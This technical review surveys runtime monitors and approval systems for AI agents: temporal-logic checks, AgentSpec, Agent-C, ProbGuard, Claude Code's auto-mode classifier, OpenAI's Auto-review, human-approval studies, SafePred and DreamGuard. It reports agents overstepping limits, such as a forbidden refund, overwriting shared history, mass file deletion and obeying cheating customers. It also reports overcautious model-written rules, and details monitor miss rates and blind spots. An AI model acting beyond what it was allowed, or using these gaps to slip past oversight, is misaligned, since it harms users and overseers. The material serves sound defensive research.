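In "cleared", nothing the agent does later can break the rule, so the verdict is "satisfied". In "unchecked", the run could still satisfy or break the rule. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) reviews how to build a finite machine that gives these verdicts for any formula in linear temporal logic. Another method, formula progression, rewrites the formula after each event to state only what remains to be done, so "restart within ten steps" becomes "restart within nine". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) contains a computer-checked proof that this method gives the right verdicts.

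Because a monitor has only the beginning of a run, *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that the monitor should keep the version of the logic for infinite runs and check what the beginning already settles. Some formulas, such as the database rule G (stop → F start), stay undecided forever. No beginning of a run can violate this rule, because it is a liveness property, and none can satisfy it for good, because the agent may always stop the database again.

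A world model can turn some undecided verdicts into definite ones, but those verdicts are only as reliable as the model. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows. If the agent has stopped the database and then deleted the only copy of the database program, the model allows no continuation in which the database restarts, so the monitor can report a violation immediately.

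### What a monitor can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. Fred Schneider studied monitors that can intervene only by ending the run before a forbidden action. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) recounts that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has grounds to end a run only when a violation is certain, and it can never be certain that a liveness property, such as "a database that goes down is eventually restarted", has been violated. Ending the run while the database is down would also guarantee that nobody restarts it.

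Jay Ligatti and colleagues gave the monitor more powers with edit automata, which can suppress, insert or replace actions. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) notes that this lets edit automata enforce some liveness properties as well. Suppose every refund must eventually have an entry in the accounts. A monitor that can insert actions could write the missing entry itself, while one that can delay actions could hold the refund until the agent proposes the entry, then release both. If the agent never proposes the entry, the monitor never releases the refund, so the accounts stay correct.

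Ligatti and colleagues judge such a monitor by its soundness and transparency. A sound monitor lets through only what satisfies the rule, and a transparent one does not interfere with runs that were already acceptable.

Delaying actions works less well for agents than for conventional programs. An agent often chooses its next call after reading the result of the last one, so if the monitor holds back a refund, the agent may wait for a confirmation number that it can't get. The monitor could return a provisional answer, but the agent would then plan around a refund that hasn't happened. Limited memory also restricts monitors, since those with a finite number of states can enforce fewer properties than the theory allows in general.

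### Rules and histories in current systems

Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way of enforcing safety on language-model agents, though they add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. AgentSpec, described by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, is among the simplest systems. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the disk-space case could look like this:

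```
rule @ask_before_delete
trigger delete
check !has_backup
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a deletion, the system runs `has_backup`, a function that somebody has to write. If the function returns "false", the system consults the user. It can instead stop, have the language model re-examine its choice, or carry out a fixed action. Evaluating a condition takes one to three milliseconds.

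In a simulated household, unguarded agents carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as pouring water over a laptop. With hand-written rules they carried out none, and completion of harmless tasks fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. Results for code were more mixed. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that agents tried to run in response to risky instructions. Most of the rest came from two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent. However, after inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers judged about one in six to be harmless.

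The rules were written for the risks in the tests, so the results show that the language can express rules for those risks, but not that an operator would think of them all. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model missed more risks, and one banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. A rule can require, for example, a successful identity check before the agent reads an order. Rules can also query the company's records for facts that the conversation doesn't contain. In one test, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account after paying by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, even though its instructions forbade it. Agent-C looked up the original payment method and blocked the call.

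Before each call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the history and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, it discards the call and has the language model generate another. With open models, it can resume generation from the start of the rejected call, which reduced output tokens by up to 54 per cent in one comparison. The table shows the share of customer-service tasks without a violation, with the safe success rate in brackets.

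| Model and tasks | No safeguard | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% (77%) | 100% (80%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% (42%) | 100% (44%) |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% (71%) | 100% (74%) |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% (38%) | 100% (43%) |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% (26%) | 100% (53%) |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% (17%) | 100% (36%) |

The weaker model gained most. Blocking a call did not usually make it fail the task, presumably because it got an error message and another attempt. Agent-C also helped when customers tried to cheat. In 17 such retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted 29 per cent of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

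Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the history compliant, but the proof has two gaps that the theory predicts. Agent-C also accepts rules of the form "after opening a file, close it". If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C can't force it to continue and can only record that the run ended in error. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the company's records, so the time-of-check problem recurs if another employee edits the order between the lookup and the refund.

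### Estimating the risk ahead

AgentSpec and Agent-C intervene when the next action would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, is designed to intervene sooner. For example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking out of the kitchen doesn't break this rule, but it makes a violation more likely.

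ProbGuard uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely one state is to follow another. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination of these facts follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

Suppose the records show that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off 70 per cent of the time and leaves the room 30 per cent of the time. Once outside, it returns in time in 80 per cent of cases and stays away too long in 20. Let k be the probability of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen, and o the probability from outside. Then

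k = 0.3 × o
o = 0.2 + 0.8 × k.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives o = 0.2 + 0.24 × o, so o = 0.2 / 0.76, or about 26 per cent, and k is about 8 per cent. The robot's chance of staying safe is therefore 92 per cent in the kitchen and 74 per cent outside. If the operator requires at least 90 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when the robot leaves, minutes before any violation. If the operator requires 95 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the stove is on.

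A shield checks whether a safe continuation exists, while ProbGuard estimates how likely this particular agent is to take it. The robot outside the kitchen clearly has a safe continuation, because it can walk back.

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun tested the system on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When the system raised an alarm, they either ended the run or added a warning to the prompt and let the agent continue.

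| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 41% | 59% |
| End the run | 50% | 21% | 41% |
| End the run | 70% | 5% | 20% |
| End the run | 90% | 3% | 10% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14% | 48% |

The warning prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs while preserving most of the useful work. But because it is only text, the agent can ignore it.

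In simulated driving, the monitor warned of every violation in advance, by up to 38.7 seconds. The longest warning came at a threshold of 70 per cent, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 30 per cent, it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven dangerous scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, which leaves a driver or planner little time to respond.

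The estimates are also less certain than they look. If the 20 per cent in the stove example came from 2 of 10 recorded absences, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent, which would put the chance of staying safe outside the kitchen anywhere from 96 down to 36 per cent. ProbGuard learned each of its chains from 30 runs, but its designers calculated that guaranteeing an estimate within 10 percentage points would have taken at least 530 runs per household task, and up to 100,000.

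More runs would not fix a poor choice of facts. The stove example records only whether ten minutes have passed, so the chain assigns the same risk to a robot that has just stepped outside and to one that has been away for nine minutes.

### Watching the model as well as the agent

All of these monitors assume some model, and a monitor can also test that model. An approval is reliable only if the model allows every course of events that can really happen, or R ⊆ M(s, π), and no check before execution can establish this. During execution, a single observation that the model had ruled out shows that the model is wrong. The approval of the remaining steps then has no basis, even if nothing bad has happened yet.

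*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes an agent that plays the ARC-AGI-3 computer games with an executable model. Its helper program stops at the first wrong prediction and saves a record of the mismatch. The agent's instructions require it to treat any mismatch as an error in the model and fix the model before continuing. The agent fully solved 15 of 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with GPT-5.4.

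It is unclear how much the stopping contributed. Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of the agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. The version that had to test its model against all recorded moves scored highest in every setting with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes only narrowly, and used far more resources. But its instructions no longer mentioned the helper program that stops when it finds a difference, so the experiment measured the value of testing a model on past moves, not the value of stopping. With the newer GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, even an agent that only had to keep written notes completed every public level. Rodionov also points out that a model that reproduces every recorded move may still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met.

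Outside games, a monitor that required an exact match between prediction and reality would stop at every step, because details such as a server's log files and clocks change constantly. It should compare the facts on which the approval depended, such as which files still exist. The comparison also comes after the action. On the Windows machine, a monitor that counted the live files after each deleted folder could have stopped the agent long before it deleted 48,000 of them, but the first folder would already have been gone. It therefore helps to run a small, reversible step before a large one, and to compare the predicted and actual results before continuing.

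### After an alarm

Blocking a single call and letting the agent try again usually takes the least effort, and Agent-C's results suggest it often works, though some blocked agents find no other way to finish and fail the task. This response is less suitable if the agent is hostile or very persistent, because each new attempt is another chance to find a gap in the rules. Asking the user brings in knowledge that the monitor lacks, but takes time. Rolling back to a saved state repairs damage only inside the system that was saved.

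Control engineers developed the Simplex architecture for machines that are already moving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its four parts: a capable primary controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The primary controller flies the aircraft or drives the car. When the monitor predicts an imminent safety violation, the switch hands control to the backup.

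The monitor has to switch to the backup while the system is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to ensure this, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by as much as the system could move before the next check. The car from the previous section needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car could accelerate for a tenth of a second before the next check, covering 2 metres and then needing 25.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking when the obstacle is 27.5 metres away.

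Designers of such systems disagree about whether to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe or to test its next manoeuvre at each step, much as model predictive shielding does. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. In its simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, the neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

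Switching to the backup too often hurts performance, since the backup is usually worse at the task. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes earlier work in which the safe controller passes information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches, and extends this idea from steering to perception.

An equivalent for a software agent would be a short, tested script that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. It might restart the database, restore the last checkpoint and notify someone. Of the systems for language-model agents above, AgentSpec comes closest because its rules can trigger a fixed action, but someone has to choose the right action for each rule.

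### When stopping is unsafe

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe default, and it is the safe choice for a runaway deletion. The agent at the Mythic Society was right to try to stop the delete command, and the safety layer made the loss worse by blocking the attempt.

In other states, stopping causes the harm. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In one traffic violation in the AgentSpec tests, a car stopped in the fast lane because of an obstacle instead of changing lanes. The rule that o1 wrote to prevent collisions made the car brake suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule made it keep a longer distance and slow down smoothly.

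ProbGuard's example has the same problem. If the monitor ends the run as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, the robot stops in the hall with the stove still on, and ten minutes later it has broken the rule that the monitor was meant to enforce. A monitor should therefore check "stop" like any other action, by predicting the state that would follow. Here the monitor should reject stopping and send the robot back to turn off the stove.

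## Approval of each action by a language model or a person

Monitors need written rules and facts that a program can look up. Much of what a coding agent does has neither. For example, no formula defines what "clean up my old branches" permits. In these cases, a person, or a language model in the person's place, reads the proposed command and reasons in words about its consequences.

### Which actions need a reviewer

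Sending every action to a reviewer would be slow and mostly unnecessary, because a coding agent spends much of its time reading files. Current systems therefore approve harmless actions by a fixed rule, run actions that are easy to undo in a sandbox or under version control, and send the rest to the reviewer. In the disk-space case, a rule would approve listing the largest directories, a script that writes only temporary files could run in a sandbox, and the command that deletes the results would go to the reviewer.

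In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

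OpenAI's Codex relies more on the sandbox, where the agent works without review. Only a request to leave the sandbox, for example to reach the network, needs approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent reviews these requests. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four rejections, the first agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

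The sorting rules matter as much as the reviewer, and users tend to loosen them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's explicit prohibitions apply in every mode. Even the mode that skips the other checks asks before running recognised commands that delete critical paths, unless the user has turned that prompt off. These rules, like the ban on `~/` in delete commands, don't depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

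### Auto mode's two stages

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and so don't need this reasoning.

Anthropic published results for this design in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 tool calls by its employees. It measured one miss rate on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and the other on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

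| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real cases | Misses, synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only lift blocks imposed by the first. It reduced false alarms from about one call in 12 to one in 250, but more than doubled both miss rates. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss could do. It probably is for an agent that edits a test project, but an agent with access to a production database might be better off with the first stage alone, despite the interruptions.

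The 17 per cent figure is the most informative of these but also the least certain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also include only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged afterwards, so they omit harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

### What the classifier receives

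The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but wrong justification could sway the classifier's decision. It also removes the tool calls' results, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions (prompt injection). A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for the agent when they look suspicious.

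Anthropic compared this choice with two alternatives. The classifier did worse on cases where agents exceeded their instructions when it also received the explanations and the results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

In the disk-space case, the classifier would receive the request for 50 gigabytes, the command that compares the directory with the backup, and the delete command. It would not receive the result of the comparison, so it could not tell whether a backup exists. It could judge whether the user asked for this deletion. It is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a general request for space would probably not cover a directory of experimental results. The classifier therefore enforces something close to G (delete → authorised),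 but can do little to enforce G copy.

By August, Anthropic had begun to supply some of the missing facts, taken from the real system rather than from a prediction. The classifier now receives a code repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work in it. Before code leaves the machine, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

### Danger and consent

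In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The action is related to the request, but the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

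*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that leave unclear how much the user has permitted. Across 253 actions that changed something, the system let through 81 per cent of those it should have stopped, partly because edits to project files don't go to the classifier. The tasks were a stress test, so 81 per cent is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, but it suggests that the 17 per cent figure depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

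When one agent delegates work to another, it becomes harder to tell what the user approved. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user message, so everything it does seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the work is delegated, while it can still compare the instruction with the user's own words. After the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews all its actions and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

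After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Most false alarms therefore delay the agent by only one further attempt. A vague request can also lead to a question to the user, which is the only reliable way to find out what the user meant.

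### How Auto-review differs

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Whatever fixed rules and project edits don't cover | Requests to leave the sandbox and certain tool calls |
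| Agent's explanations | Removed | Visible messages included |
| Results of tool calls | Removed | Included |
| When the agent must stop | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |

In the disk-space case, Auto-review could read the result of the comparison or check the backup server itself. This access helps it judge the danger, but also exposes it to the agent's framing and to text from outside. Anthropic's comparison supports using the narrower input, but it covered one model, one set of instructions and 52 cases, and its reviewer could not look anything up.

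Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort, approved 99.1 per cent of real requests to leave the sandbox, so no more than 0.9 per cent of requests were false alarms. The approval rate does not show how many approvals were mistakes, because real traffic contains few dangerous requests. On synthetic cases, the reviewer missed 9.7 per cent of the actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions and 0.7 per cent of those caused by the main kinds of prompt injection. The miss rate for prompt injection rises to 9.8 per cent when destructive deletions and tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that these additional cases were not serious.

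These figures can't be used to rank the two systems, because each company wrote its own test cases. The closest to a direct comparison is a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap has little to do with the reviewers, because without any reviewer the average success rate was already only 0.09 per cent against the Claude models, compared with 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review thus prevented about 70 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

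Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review provides no guarantees and does not defend against a model that hides its intentions. It judges only the requests that reach it, and such a model's requests may look harmless.

### How well people review

An alternative is to have the user approve each action, which was Claude Code's default until 2026. Anthropic tested this approach with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor paid to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

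| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If commands had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, 943 would have been stopped, six more than the classifier stopped alone. People rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

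The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own server is at risk. But people usually pay more attention when they know they are being evaluated. Ownership alone seems unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points, though the 13.6 per cent figure does not measure the catch rate of an engineer working on a production database.

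A more important limit is that the study tested only whether people recognise danger. The vendor inserted a command unrelated to the tester's request, so the tester had clearly not consented to it. The classifier is good at such cases but weak where a user has said something that might count as permission. Users have an advantage in those unclear cases because they know what they meant, but the study couldn't measure it. The study also does not report the classifier's false-alarm rate at this level of detection.

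In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, compared with 3 per cent of single prompts. The higher rate indicates that people read plans, though it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because someone may reject a plan simply to get a better one. A plan appears once, in words the user can compare with the original request, whereas a shell command may make no sense without the commands that came before it. This is a reason to have people review plans and a machine review single commands, provided that something also checks whether the agent keeps to the plan.

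Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the mode, because people choose which mode to use, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where serious harm is probably more common anyway.

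Anthropic evidently finds the evidence sufficient. Its staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, and by December 2026 it was the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given the 13.6 per cent figure, that advice is useful only if there are few enough reviews for people to read what they approve.

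### SafePred: asking a model what will happen

None of these reviewers has to state what an action will lead to. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafePred* that this makes them miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent has to get a Python project running and changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The change looks like a repair because the project now works, but it breaks other programs that needed the old version, and fixing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

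SafePred uses a language model as its world model. Before each action, the model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the last few steps, the agent's current plan and a list of safety rules. In a single response it then writes

1. what will change on the screen,
2. how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it creates an obstacle or can't be undone,
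3. which rules the action would break, and why,
4. what the agent should do instead, if it would break any.

SafePred calculates a risk score from the violated rules. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. The second item is a general judgement about the future rather than a simulation of each later step, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable as errors accumulate.

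They tested it with a GPT-4o agent on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections on websites. HarmonyGuard, the strongest alternative in most of the comparison, checks actions against the rules without predicting anything.

| | No safeguard | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, no violation | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| OS-Harm, safe success rate | 22% | 23% | 34% |
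| WASP, no violation | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, safe success rate | 51.2% | 67.9% | 96.4% |

With SafePred, the agent broke fewer rules and completed more tasks, which is unusual for a safeguard. But SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens used on OS-Harm and tripled the running time.

There is much less evidence about delayed harm, the problem SafePred was built to address. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve it. The agent avoided violations in 41 of these without a safeguard and in all 44 with SafePred. Chen and colleagues give a safe success rate of 34 per cent for these tasks, but that appears to be the figure for all 100. Going by their other results, the agent safely completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred and 10 without it.

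The larger gains may not have come from prediction either. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had several checkers label each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent, and a general safety classifier 89.4 per cent with fewer false alarms. SafePred was hardly more accurate than checkers that predict nothing, so much of its advantage probably comes from the advice it gives after a block. The ablations support this. When the researchers kept the predictions and removed the step-by-step advice, the agent still broke no rules on the tasks with delayed harm, but it completed only seven of them.

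### DreamGuard: a smaller model that keeps a running state

A language model that rereads the history before every action can take several seconds each time. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a small recurrent network, which stores what has happened so far as a fixed-length list of numbers. The network updates this list at each step, so the computation per step stays about the same however long the run gets.

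Their example of accumulated risk is an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a working folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential file. For each proposed action, DreamGuard predicts its next internal state and computes two scores from it. The first, h, estimates whether this action would itself cause harm. The second estimates whether the run is heading towards harm, and DreamGuard smooths it over time in two ways, giving a long-running average u and a recent average v. Apart from adjustable weights, the combined score is

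S = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − u)(1 − v).

With h = 0.1, u = 0.4 and v = 0.5, S is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.73, which is high even though no single signal is strong. DreamGuard blocks the action if h exceeds one threshold and holds it if S exceeds another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the scores of safe runs, so that only a chosen share of those runs would cause an alarm.

To teach the network about early signs, they also labelled the steps before the first harmful action. The step k places before that action gets the value exp(−(k − 1)/ρ), where ρ controls how fast the value falls as k increases. With ρ = 2, the three steps before the harmful action get 1, 0.61 and 0.37, counting back from it.

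Each check takes 25 milliseconds on average. Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with several other safeguards, including SafePred, on recorded runs. In this comparison, a miss is an unsafe run with no intervention, and a false alarm is a safe run with at least one.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard, misses | DreamGuard, false alarms | SafePred, misses | SafePred, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 3.7% | 63.0% | 44.4% |
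| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 29.4% | 66.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 25.8% | 13.6% | 62.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8% | 9.8% | 85.3% | 30.8% |

The first row, SafetyDrift, is the least representative. DreamGuard learned from other runs of the same benchmark, and judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On the other three benchmarks, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs. It intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, but in only 34.8 per cent on ASSE-Security.

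SafePred's poor results and the 97.6 per cent in its own paper come from tests that measure different things. Chen and colleagues checked whether agents that received SafePred's advice broke a rule, and many agents would have followed the rules without it. The other test used recorded runs, where advice can't change what the agent does, so it measured only SafePred's verdicts. DreamGuard outputs scores without advice, so a blocked agent learns that something is wrong but not what. Lin and colleagues list revising blocked actions as a possible extension.

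### Whether the predictions do the work

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard with four agents on digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, and on simulated household tasks. They ran each agent without predictions, with an optional prediction tool, and with a gate that checked its actions against a prediction and sent back the risky ones. By default, the same model served as agent and predictor. The table shows how the results changed from no predictions to the gate. The first two columns are scores out of 100, and the last is the percentage of household tasks with a confirmed safe success.

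| Agent | Workflows, keeping to the rules | Workflows, completion | Household, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate made all four agents follow the rules more closely in the workflows, but three of them completed less work. In the household, it helped only Gemini. The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household.

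The optional tool had less effect. Agents consulted it in 25 to 47 per cent of the workflows and in at most 16 per cent of the household tasks. In the workflows, they usually changed their next action after consulting it, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most a fifth of the time. Two of the four agents followed the rules slightly less well with the tool than without it. In several recorded runs, an agent that had already prepared an action treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation. One of these agents then filed a report that counted as a violation under the benchmark.

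Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven predictors could tell, from recorded runs, whether the current action or a particular later one would break a rule. Overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are harmless, but several models found far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first step. The drop was comparatively small for Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained to predict how software responds. Later actions are harder to judge because the agent's choices in between affect the outcome. To predict whether the fourth action will break a rule, for example, a model has to guess those choices as well as the consequences of the current action.

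Zhao and colleagues got their most striking result when they replaced the explanation in the predictions with unrelated text. Qwen's score for keeping to the rules rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains don't require the agent to make faithful use of the prediction. This is true of the explanation, but the experiment left the verdict of risky or safe intact, so the gate could still stop the right actions. An agent that is blocked without a usable reason will probably finish fewer tasks and break fewer rules along the way.

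They also reversed the verdicts, so that the gate tended to block actions the predictor considered safe and allow those it considered risky. Qwen then scored 90.1 for keeping to the rules, higher than with correct verdicts, but it scored only 13.7 for completion and so had few opportunities to break a rule.

In the last variant, the gate used the result of a dry run of each proposed action instead of a prediction, which gave it accurate information about the next step. This raised Gemini's score for following the rules from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly increased completion, but Gemini still broke rules later in its runs. Qwen and GLM did no better than with ordinary predictions.

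A correct prediction can fail to prevent harm, as happened in one household run. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator had no switch for the strip, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor's output still identified the strip as live but now put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour and the run failed its safety check. A written rule against pouring next to a live power strip would have blocked both attempts.

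## Measuring whether the checking works

In the household run with the kettle, the gate blocked one of two dangerous proposals, and the agent still poured water beside a live power strip. The block rate of 50 per cent doesn't show how the run ended. If an agent can make several attempts, only one dangerous proposal has to get through. The block rate also doesn't show whether the agent finished its task.

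### Safe and unsafe success

It is more informative to classify whole tasks. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, split the success rate into two parts:

success = safe success + unsafe success.

A run is a success if it ends in the right state, and a safe success if the agent also broke no rules along the way. In the disk-space case, freeing 50 gigabytes by deleting the only copy of the results is an unsafe success. Some runs break a rule and also fail, so a full report includes the share of all runs in which the agent broke a rule.

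Sah and colleagues tested two small open models on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In a third of the 2,970 runs, the agent acted unchecked. In the rest, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each proposed action, either with general instructions or with the company's rules added. The table compares the unchecked runs with those in which the reviewer had the rules.

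| Model and tasks | Unchecked: safe success | Unchecked: unsafe success | Reviewed: safe success | Reviewed: unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 28.0% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

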